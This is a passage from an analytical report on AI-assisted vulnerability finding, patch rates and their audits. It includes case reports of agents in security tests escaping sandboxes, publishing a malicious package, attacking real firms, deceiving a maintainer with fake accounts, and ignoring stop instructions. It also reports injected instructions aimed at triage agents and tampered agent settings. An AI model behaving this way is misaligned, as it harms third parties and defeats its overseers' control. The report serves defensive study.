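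Anthropic also misses some patches. Maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that the company then relies on Claude to search for the change. The count of reports, meanwhile, includes some that will never need a patch. Nobody outside Anthropic checked the 3,225 direct reports before Anthropic sent them, so they may include false alarms. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reports after finding that many duplicated its own other findings.

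The plain percentage also counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity, or 14%, but only 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. Maintainers probably dealt with the worst flaws first. They may also have put more trust in reports that a firm had checked, which was the case for most of the severe flaws. Anthropic then had another 827 confirmed severe flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone.

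Anthropic's figure of two weeks for the average time to patch a severe flaw also needs careful interpretation, because it can include only flaws that have been patched. If maintainers patch one flaw in ten after two weeks and leave the other nine open, the average is still two weeks.

Patching does not seem to have sped up as the reports increased. The dashboard showed 421 patches in late August, so maintainers patched about 24 flaws a week from May to August and about 21 a week from then until November. At that pace, clearing the reports still open in November would take almost four years, although some need no patch and Anthropic may not know of every repair.

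Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project has fixed it, and warns that this does not mean many people have installed the fix. For a library like NSS, the project first publishes a new version containing the fix. Each product that contains the library then has to adopt that version, and the owner of each machine has to update the product and often restart it.

### Outside checks on Anthropic's figures

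Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry shows little more than a hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, and changing one character of the description would change the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same.

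The hash prevents Anthropic from quietly rewriting a finding, but it does not prove that the flaw is real or when Anthropic found it. The date beside each entry comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash. An outsider would need a saved copy of the page to show that an entry existed on a given day.

In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, compared the ledger with other records. Garrity counted only 27 fixed findings in it, although Anthropic had announced 88 public advisories. The ledger also lacked the one CVE record that Anthropic had mentioned when it launched Glasswing, for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The dashboard now lists it. Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace so far, even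 if its models found no more.

Garrity (2026) checked again about five months after the launch, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the counts still did not match. The ledger listed 202 fixed findings and the dashboard 421. Anthropic had updated the ledger only in two large batches, which might account for some of the difference.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. This is weak evidence against the rate, since Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to its description requires a new hash, and a duplicate of a known flaw is still a real flaw. A better objection is that the security firms decide which findings count as real, and the maintainers, who know the software best, may disagree. Garrity's audit includes one such case, in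 which curl's maintainers confirmed a vulnerability in only one of five findings from Mythos Preview.

The disagreement over severity is larger. Anthropic reports that Claude and the outside firms chose the same rating for 88% of 1,868 findings. But the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of Claude's 302 critical ratings. The sample also favours Claude, because it covers only findings in the ledger, where Anthropic puts severe ones first. Among valid findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also chose one of those two ratings for 69% in May, compared with 96% in the November sample.

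Maintainers gave lower ratings still. Among findings that both had rated by the time of Garrity's second audit, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects' own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. That may well be right, but a maintainer with many reports still cannot rely on Claude's ratings to decide which to read first.

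Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier case, the security company AISLE had found and repaired a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report arrived. These cases are evidence about the overlap *q*, the share of attackers' flaws that defenders also find. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed at the time, so 18 is about 9%. The real overlap between Anthropic and other searchers is probably higher, because Anthropic looks for existing fixes before it writes a report, and the 18 are cases where it missed the fix or the fix appeared while the report waited. On the other hand, a programmer can remove a flaw without noticing it while rewriting the code around it.

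Others can therefore find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports a recent example involving two flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. The security company Calif found one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. An attacker with a similar model could have done the same.

### The rise in published vulnerabilities

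Epoch AI, a research group, counted the CVE records from 21 established software organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Linux and Mozilla. Anthropic does not control these records. In June 2026 the organisations published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities as in the busiest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). The number they classed as high-risk grew from 131 to about 350.

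These figures make it unlikely that AI companies merely relabelled old findings. They also fit Mosk's result that disclosures grew faster at US firms with early access to Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI notes that part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws, and its method cannot separate the effect of better tools from that of more effort. The catalogue also omits flaws that people have found but not yet published.

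Most published flaws existed before anyone reported them, so a rise in their number does not mean that software has become worse. But when more flaws are published, the owners of affected machines have more fixes to install, and attackers learn where to look on machines that are out of date.

### OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws

Anthropic's backlog is mostly reports that still need a patch, whereas OpenAI has tried to send a patch with each report. In mid-October 2026 it ran a chain of agents on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system used in Android phones and much of the cloud. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the agents found 948 flaws that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost 1.2 million dollars in model fees, or about 1,280 dollars per flaw. An earlier OpenAI model had produced 24 exploits of this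 kind by June.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one group of agents picked out the roughly 7% of the Linux code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines and then built 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI grouped the exploits by cause, which left 948 distinct flaws.

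People still had to check the results. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 had taken control through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. If nobody had noticed, patching the assigned flaw would have left the flaw the exploit actually used open. OpenAI then added an automatic check for this mistake. Its researchers also review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the maintainers. The 1,280 dollars per flaw does not include their time, and Pesoli and colleagues' cost formula suggests that this kind of work is now the expensive part.

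After ten days, the kernel's developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws, and patches for another 43 were in a staging area. A further 299 were under public discussion, leaving 545 in none of these groups. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* describes the 61 as flaws that the maintainers had already repaired by the time OpenAI finished its analysis, so they do not count as OpenAI patches that maintainers accepted. OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches by early November, but Help Net Security's account gives no count of the patches that maintainers merged.

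If TechRadar's reading is right, the Linux run is also evidence that OpenAI and others are finding many of the same flaws. Other people had dealt with 6% of the flaws within ten days of the search. The 299 flaws under discussion may include some that OpenAI reported itself, but if others reported them all, as many as 43% of the flaws were known outside the company. That would fit the daily duplicates that Linux developers have described. The figure would probably be much lower for obscure software, because fewer people search it.

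OpenAI also tested the agents on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's hardened kernel, from which Google has removed many of the parts that attackers use. The agents produced 21 exploits for 32,936 dollars, or about 1,570 dollars each. The hardening raised the average cost of an exploit by less than a quarter. It may still have greatly reduced the number of flaws to find, but a cost comparison cannot show that.

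### Patches from OpenAI's other programmes

More is known about acceptance in Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI and its partners work with dozens of open-source projects and first ask each project's maintainers what help they want. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that engineers from Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in DARPA's contest, manually reviewed every security issue before a maintainer received it. It says they did this because OpenAI's models produce many false positives. The engineers also remove duplicates, correct severity ratings and submit patches in the form each project prefers.

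Trail of Bits' public tally of the programme at one point listed 2,036 reports across 70 code bases. Projects had merged fixes for 466, or 23%, and 213 more had a fix open for review. The tally labels the remaining 1,357 "reported + confirmed", but this cannot be exact because the total includes reports closed during triage.

The rate is almost twice Anthropic's 12%. Sending a patch with the report may be the reason, but the two programmes differ in other ways, including the projects they chose and the age and severity of their reports. The Trail of Bits list also shows that a total is a poor measure of risk. Many entries concern Scapy, a tool for analysing network traffic, and dozens describe nearly the same failure, in which malformed traffic makes Scapy stop recording. Each is a separate bug with its own fix, but together they probably matter less than a single flaw that lets a stranger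 take over a web server.

Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for companies to scan their own code, has far larger numbers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reported in June that the tool had scanned more than 30 million code changes in 30,000 code bases since March, and that software had judged more than 500,000 findings to be fixed. According to CyberMaterial, human reviewers had marked about 70,000 as fixed.

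The smaller, human-checked figure is more useful because an automatic check may count a finding as fixed when the warning disappears, which can happen if a programmer simply deletes or moves the code. Even the human-checked figure counts findings rather than confirmed vulnerabilities, and outsiders cannot inspect private code to see what changed. Calculating a repair rate would also require the total number of findings.

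Companies seem to repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair open-source software. Anthropic says its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of a similar product, Claude Security. That was more than 20 times the number of open-source patches on Anthropic's dashboard at the time. A company that runs the scanner can order its own programmers to fix a flaw, whereas a flaw reported in open-source software usually has to wait for a volunteer.

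### Big Sleep, CodeMender and Chrome

Google began with separate agents for finding and repairing flaws. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, built Big Sleep to find them. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reported in 2025 that Big Sleep had found 20 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects such as the video library FFmpeg. That number was notable at the time but is tiny by current standards. Google's *A summer of security* explains that Google lists Big Sleep's publicly disclosed flaws on an issue tracker, so outsiders can check each one.

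CodeMender writes patches using a debugger, fuzzing and comparisons between the old and new programs. A language model criticises each patch, and Google's researchers review it before submitting it. Popa and Flynn (2025) report in *Introducing CodeMender* that, in six months of development, CodeMender produced 72 security fixes that went into open-source projects, including one with 4.5 million lines of code. They do not say how many patches the researchers rejected or how many the projects turned down, so the 72 fixes cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

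One of CodeMender's jobs was to remove a whole class of mistakes from libwebp, a widely used image library. It added notes to the code stating how much memory each piece of data may use, and the compiler uses these notes to insert a check before each access. In the copying loop, such a check would stop the program before it wrote the 65th character. Attackers had used a memory error in libwebp against iPhones in 2023, and Popa and Flynn say the checks would have made that error impossible to exploit. Majumdar and Chavan's model supports this kind of repair because it also covers flaws that nobody has found yet. Google Cloud now sells CodeMender to other companies.

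Google, with Chrome, is the clearest case of an organisation that handles the whole process itself. It fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, and SecurityWeek reports that Google attributes this year's surge to AI. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* describes a process in which one agent proposes several patches, another picks the best, and a third writes tests before a person reviews the result. The 1,072 total includes fixes from any source, not just patches that agents wrote.

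Big Sleep and CodeMender also check new changes to Chrome's code every day. In May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. That is far fewer than the 1,072, but a flaw caught at this stage needs no disclosure or update, so it avoids every later delay and attackers never have a chance to use it.

All these companies sell the models or tools they describe, and they choose which counts to publish. Public patches and advisories can confirm that the agents found real flaws and that maintainers thought them worth fixing. The totals cannot show how many flaws remain, because nobody knows how many there were at the start. They also cannot show how many attacks the fixes prevented, since that depends on which of the fixed flaws attackers had found or would soon have found, and on whether potential victims installed the patches in time.

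### Time to exploit

The mean time to exploit of minus seven days comes from M-Trends 2026, a yearly report that Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, publishes on its investigations. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Czarniak (2026) takes the figure to mean that attackers often exploit a flaw a week before a patch exists.

The mean alone does not support the word "often". Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it. The mean is (9 × 10 − 160)/10, or minus seven days, even though users had ten days to install nine of the ten patches. The median is plus ten. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can make the mean negative, so it matters a good deal whether an analyst excludes them.

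The measure also covers only flaws that attackers used, so most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard may never enter it. It depends on when investigators noticed the first attack, which may have happened earlier.

M-Trends 2026 draws on investigations from 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its mean cannot show whether this year's defensive work has helped. Google counted 100 zero-days used in real attacks in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*, so the number had not been rising steadily either.

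Faster installation cannot prevent an attack that comes before the patch. Somebody has to find the flaw earlier, or another layer of defence has to stop the attack. This is one of the better arguments for using agents to search code for flaws before its release, as Google does with Chrome.

### Installing the patch

CERT-EU estimated that large organisations take 30 to 60 days to install a patch after its release, and Guo and colleagues cited an average of 471 days for hospitals. The hospital figure is too old to describe hospitals today, but the range is still wide enough to show that the organisations slowest to patch lose most when attacks come sooner. The table compares each delay with Mandiant's 2018 mean and its latest mean.

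| Time to install | Compared with an attack 63 days after the patch | Compared with an attack 7 days before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33 days early | 37 days late |
| 60 days | 3 days early | 67 days late |
| 471 days | 408 days late | 478 days late |

A hospital that took 471 days was already far too late in 2018. The change since then hurts careful organisations more, because a month or two of testing used to be barely quick enough. The comparison is rough, since averages don't show the fastest attacks or the slowest owners.

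So far, AI has increased the number of patches more than it has shortened these delays. In May, Anthropic noted that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing. Anthropic described this as a faster rollout, but it was referring to patches that vendors had released, not patches that customers had installed. Customers who test each update before installing it now have more to test.

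Under OpenAI's plan for serious flaws, maintainers would test a patch before it becomes public, partly by having a model look for ways round it. They would then give early notice to the organisations that need it most. A Linux distributor, for example, could adapt the fix for an older version, and a security company could write a firewall rule that blocks the attack. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance early notice against that risk, and how to repair old versions that no longer receive security updates.

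While owners wait, they can limit what an intruder could do. OpenAI recommends isolation tools such as Firecracker, which runs programs inside small virtual machines. These tools need patches too. One of the severe flaws in Anthropic's published records was in Firecracker and let a program inside the virtual machine reach memory outside it.

An organisation with thousands of patches to install must also choose an order. Czarniak suggests a score from 0 to 100:

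score = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × exposure + 0.4 × threat

Exposure is 100 for a system that faces the internet and holds customers' data, and 25 for an internal system with nothing sensitive on it. Threat is 100 if relevant attackers are already using the flaw and 25 if an exploit is only theoretical. A flaw with a severity of 98 scores 39.6 if it is on an internal system with nothing sensitive and an exploit is only theoretical. A flaw with a severity of 65 scores 93 if attackers are using it against an internet-facing customer database, so the team should install that patch first.

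Czarniak raises the threat value to 75 for any kind of flaw that autonomous agents can easily exploit, which would add 20 points to the first flaw's score. This makes sense while agents are good at exploiting only some kinds of flaw. If they become good at exploiting most kinds, nearly every flaw will get the extra points, and the threat value will be less useful to a team choosing between flaws.

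OpenAI has sketched a more ambitious plan for software that constantly scans the whole internet and either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the systems itself. Such scans could also count how many machines still run a faulty version, which Anthropic's dashboard does not show. They would miss most equipment on a hospital's internal network, because a scanner on the public internet cannot reach it.

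## Case reports of attackers' agents and of defensive agents that went wrong

Delays in installing patches do more harm when attackers can quickly turn each new patch into an attack. In November 2026, Google reported that someone had fully automated this process.

### Attacks built from patches

Google's threat researchers found a program called exploit_agent, connected to several language models, on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the program compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* adds that it did not wait for anyone's approval before attacking sites still running the old version.

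Comparing a program's code before and after a patch leaves much less to study than searching the whole program, and for the copying loop it would leave a single line. Security researchers use the term n-day for a flaw that the software's makers have fixed but that attackers can still exploit on any machine without the patch.

Publishing a patch therefore starts a race between owners and attackers. Suppose the owners of 1,000 machines install a patch at a steady rate over 60 days. Attackers who need 30 days to write an exploit will find 500 machines still unpatched, while those who need one day will find about 983. Withholding the patch would be worse, because all 1,000 would stay open to anyone who already knew the flaw. Attackers could always look for the flaw by comparing the patched and unpatched versions, but this is slow work, and Google says they now use AI to do it.

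The server also held data stolen from victims, scripts for guessing passwords, and tools that install back doors or remove those of rival attackers. Comments in a settings file were in Russian, and the records suggest the attacker was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Google has not said who the attacker was. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that this was the first time Google had identified an attacker that used language models for every step from finding a flaw to gaining access.

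That is good evidence that the whole chain can work outside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence of how well it works, since the password scripts could account for some of the stolen data. One comment called the project a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing it. Google discovered the project because the operator was careless, and a careful one might have been doing the same thing earlier, undetected.

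In May, Google had reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The task in the November case was easier, because the patch pointed to the flaw, but no person had to take part. Google also reported 22 zero-day exploits in August, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. Patch comparison cannot explain that rise, because zero-day exploits by definition do not depend on a patch.

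The campaign against PaperCut shows that attacks on known flaws can reach many victims. Information Age reports that the attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets. Other attackers are using free tools that security testers wrote for legitimate work. On 13 November the FBI warned about one of these, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. Google notes that these tools work fast rather than stealthily and leave traces that make them easier to detect, though it expects that to change.

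Help Net Security describes break-ins in which attackers ran language models on a victim's cloud account, sometimes running up more than 100,000 dollars in charges in a day. In the economic model of Guo and colleagues, this lowers the attacker's cost *C_A* without any improvement in the technology. Failed attacks can also take up defenders' time. After two PHP patches came out in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and people had to check each one.

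### Coding agents as targets

Attackers have also begun to use programmers' own AI tools against them. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes another finding in Google's report, about attacks on cryptocurrency platforms in the US and Europe. A suspected North Korean group changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it downloaded a back door when the user next started it. The group also created GitHub access tokens named after Microsoft's Copilot, so that its activity would look like that of an ordinary AI tool.

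The settings file can make the software run a command as it starts, so the attack did not rely on prompt injection. Labels on the model's input would not have stopped it, nor would a reference monitor that checks only the model's tool calls. Running the whole agent in a sandbox with a short list of permitted websites could have blocked the download. The case also shows why a team should review changes to an agent's settings as carefully as changes to code.

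A second case closely resembles the hostile comment above the copying loop. In July 2026 an AI agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing posted an issue on GitHub with instructions inside an HTML comment. A person viewing the page would not see them, but software that fetched the issue through GitHub's API would receive them. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the text addressed AI triage agents and named Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

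A design with data labels would have marked the issue as untrusted and refused to run a script based on it. A reference monitor that allowed a triage agent only to read issues and post comments would also have blocked the script. The institute reports that the attempt failed, so the case shows that attackers now target triage agents, but not that the agents obey planted instructions. Shah's tests with planted log entries suggest that whether an agent obeys would depend heavily on the model.

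Visible signs of AI use may attract such attacks. The project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to Claude Code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the institute's researchers replayed the incident, the attacking agent often treated this file as evidence that the maintainer was also an AI agent. The file is just as likely to mean that a human maintainer uses an AI assistant.

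Czarniak advises companies to treat their own code as untrusted when an agent scans it, because an outsider may have written one of its comments or components. An agent that submits patches should receive credentials that expire quickly and work only for the repository and branch under review. A hijacked agent could still damage that branch, but could not use those credentials to change the company's other software.

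### Anthropic's four incidents

An agent can also harm strangers when nobody has attacked it. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a simulated machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had mistakenly left a connection open. The models also ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

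| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used credentials leaked by a machine that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
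| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task |

PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. If so, the harm was limited only because no one else happened to install it in that time.

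In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind about how far that belief excused them. When researchers showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the model judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly recognised such evidence as real only about 1% of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

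Its researchers then replayed parts of the run with changes. When they gave the model stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before it committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, as before. Only a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

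Another replay tested a reminder to stay within the hosts named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of runs when it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. A company that uses an agent for penetration testing should therefore not rely on a sentence in the prompt to keep the agent away from other people's machines.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads the reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. The company's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour. The reasoning would not have affected a reference monitor with a fixed list of permitted addresses.

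### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The Institute's incident involved much the same kind of exercise, but the Institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

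The most serious run lasted 34 hours. According to The Hacker News, the agent found a public project whose name matched a keyword from the exercise, and wrongly inferred that the project was connected to the exercise. It offered the project a working bug fix with malware hidden inside. When a bystander warned that the code was dangerous, the agent denied it, rewrote the history of its changes and used a second fake account to vouch for the first. The maintainer refused the change.

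An alarm about traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where data comes from, alerted the institute's security team on 28 July. The team stopped every run within an hour, but the agents' actions had begun on 25 July. The institute concedes that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and that in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. Agents in other runs misbehaved even with the right instructions.

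Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that attacking would cause real harm. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

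Five of the six other models in that comparison also often attacked in situations where they had called attacking harmful. Anthropic's replays suggest a sharper difference between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three others. The results may differ partly because the institute resumed the run just as the agent was about to submit malicious code, whereas Anthropic measured whether a model would start the attack. A model that would not start an attack might still continue one already under way.

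Newer models behaved better in some of these replays, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 improved. If so, the replays are weaker evidence of how it would behave without that suspicion.

### Why an agent's reach needs a limit

Most secure agent designs are meant to stop an attacker's text from choosing the agent's actions, but in these incidents the agents were pursuing the task their own testers had given them. Dongol's comparison with an agent that never obeys injected instructions would not detect the problem, because such an agent could do the same damage while pursuing the same goal.

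Data labels also fit these tasks badly. An agent that breaks into a practice network has to act on untrusted data it finds there, such as a password in a file, so a policy strict enough to prevent the attack would also block the exercise. The simplest protection is to give the agent no route to anyone else's systems. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

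An agent that needs tools from the internet requires a finer limit. The testers could copy the tools into the practice network in advance, or let the agent download from a few approved sites but upload nothing to them. The second option is difficult because a rule that allows connections to PyPI would have to distinguish downloading a package from publishing one, and a rule for GitHub would have to make the same distinction for code. Such a rule is a reference monitor, but it has to control the network connection itself. If it checks only the agent's official tools, a program that the agent writes can bypass it.

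UK AISI has since adopted fine-grained network controls for its cyber ranges. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Zhuo and colleagues' plan to train attacking agents in isolated ranges depends on meeting the same requirement, and these cases show that experienced organisations sometimes fail to meet it.

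### A weakness that no ordinary patch can fix

Isolation and patches address faults in particular systems, but a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is present in every correct program that uses it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government first. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

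The weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. For most organisations, switching takes much longer than installing a patch, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method and some old devices may never be able to. Anyone who recorded traffic encrypted with the old method could also try to read it later.

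The exploit_agent case helps explain the secrecy. Naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look, much as a patch does, and owners would need far longer to respond than they do to a patch. But without the name, it is hard for owners to decide which systems to move first.

Anthropic had been able to publish an earlier set of results in full. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected systems in use. The HAWK result also shows that a scheme designed to resist quantum computers can still be insecure.

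The HAWK attack is easier for others to check than the AES attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK attack's code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers keys. The AES attack only makes a search faster, so checking it takes more expertise. A proof in Lean can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly.

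Green also argues (quoted in Willison, 2026) that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms and can test the new ones before depending on them.

Verified software would not have prevented the problem. A program proved to carry out an encryption method exactly will also reproduce any weakness in that method. Agent designs can also inherit such a weakness. Rajagopalan and Rao's design relies on signed instructions, so it would need a new signature scheme if attackers learned to forge signatures under the old one.

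| Case | Reference monitor or data labels | Isolation from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks built from patches | No help, because the attacker controls the agent | Protects only systems that can do without public access |
| Altered Claude Code settings | No help if they cover only the model's actions | A restricted sandbox could block the download |
| Hidden comment for triage agents | Either could block the harmful action | Could stop stolen data from leaving, but not every harmful change |
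| Anthropic's four incidents | Labels fit badly; a monitor would have to control all network traffic | Would have prevented all four |
| The UK institute's test | The same | Would have prevented the outside attacks, but the agents would have needed their tools in advance |
| Weak cryptographic algorithms | No help | Reduces exposure but does not repair the algorithm |

### How much a single case can prove

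One well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens. The institute's test shows that a model can deceive real people to complete a task without being told to deceive them. Google's server shows that an attacker has connected every step from a patch to an attack. Neither case shows how common the behaviour is.

Even cases with a known number of runs do not give a general rate. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The institute found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The two organisations used different models and tasks, and the institute also counted milder actions. In the institute's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

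Several cases can also share one cause. Irregular built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular made the same mistake in a test of OpenAI's models, one of which attacked a real target. A correctly configured network might have prevented the incidents at both developers.

Replays are better at identifying causes, because researchers can change one piece of evidence and keep the rest the same. But the 83% in Anthropic's replays is the chance of an attack after a run has reached a chosen point, and most of the 43 original runs with Mythos 5 involved no unsanctioned action. To estimate the risk from a new defensive agent, its owner would need to know how often it reaches such a point, which depends on the tasks it receives and the systems it can reach.

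## Surveys, testimony and policy records on who pays for defence

An owner who tests a new defensive agent thoroughly pays for the tests, while much of the benefit goes to strangers the agent might otherwise have harmed. Mismatches like this are common in computer security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson described how cash-machine fraud depended on who was liable for it. In the US, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, even though they spent more on security than US banks.

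Anderson concluded that problems are likely wherever the party who could protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails.

### A repair that nobody has a reason to start

Suppose the faulty copying loop is in a free library that one volunteer maintains. A vendor builds the library into a billing program and sells the program to 200 clinics. Each clinic has a 1% chance this year of an attack through the flaw, and an attack would cost the clinic $100,000.

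| Party | Part in the repair | Cost of that part | Own expected loss without the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Writes the patch | 2,000 dollars of unpaid time | None |
| Vendor | Tests and ships it | 3,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars in lost business |
| 200 clinics | Install it | 100 dollars each | 1,000 dollars each |

The whole repair costs 25,000 dollars and prevents an expected loss of 201,000. But the maintainer would spend 2,000 dollars and save nothing, and the vendor would spend at least 3,000 and save 1,000. A single clinic that paid for both the maintainer's and the vendor's work would also lose money. The clinics could split the 5,000 dollars at 25 dollars each, but each would prefer the others to pay, and most have never heard of the library.

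If AI makes attacks five times as likely, the clinics' expected loss rises to a million dollars, while the maintainer still loses nothing. If the vendor's loss grows in proportion, it reaches 5,000 dollars, just enough to cover the cost of its own work and the maintainer's.

Vendors have often behaved like the one in the example. CERT-EU writes that the market rewarded them for releasing products quickly, while users bore most of the cost of flaws that nobody had looked for. Anderson explains that this can be rational because software becomes more valuable as more people use it and customers find it expensive to switch, so the first product to attract many users may keep them even if a later one is safer.

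### From junk reports to too many good ones

The best-documented maintainer is Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project and has worked on it full-time since 2019, paid through support contracts. Until January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty that paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, Stenberg said the top prize was why "every report is labeled critical". Many reports were invented by AI and described crashes that had never happened in functions that did not exist. Stenberg added a form that asked senders whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it.

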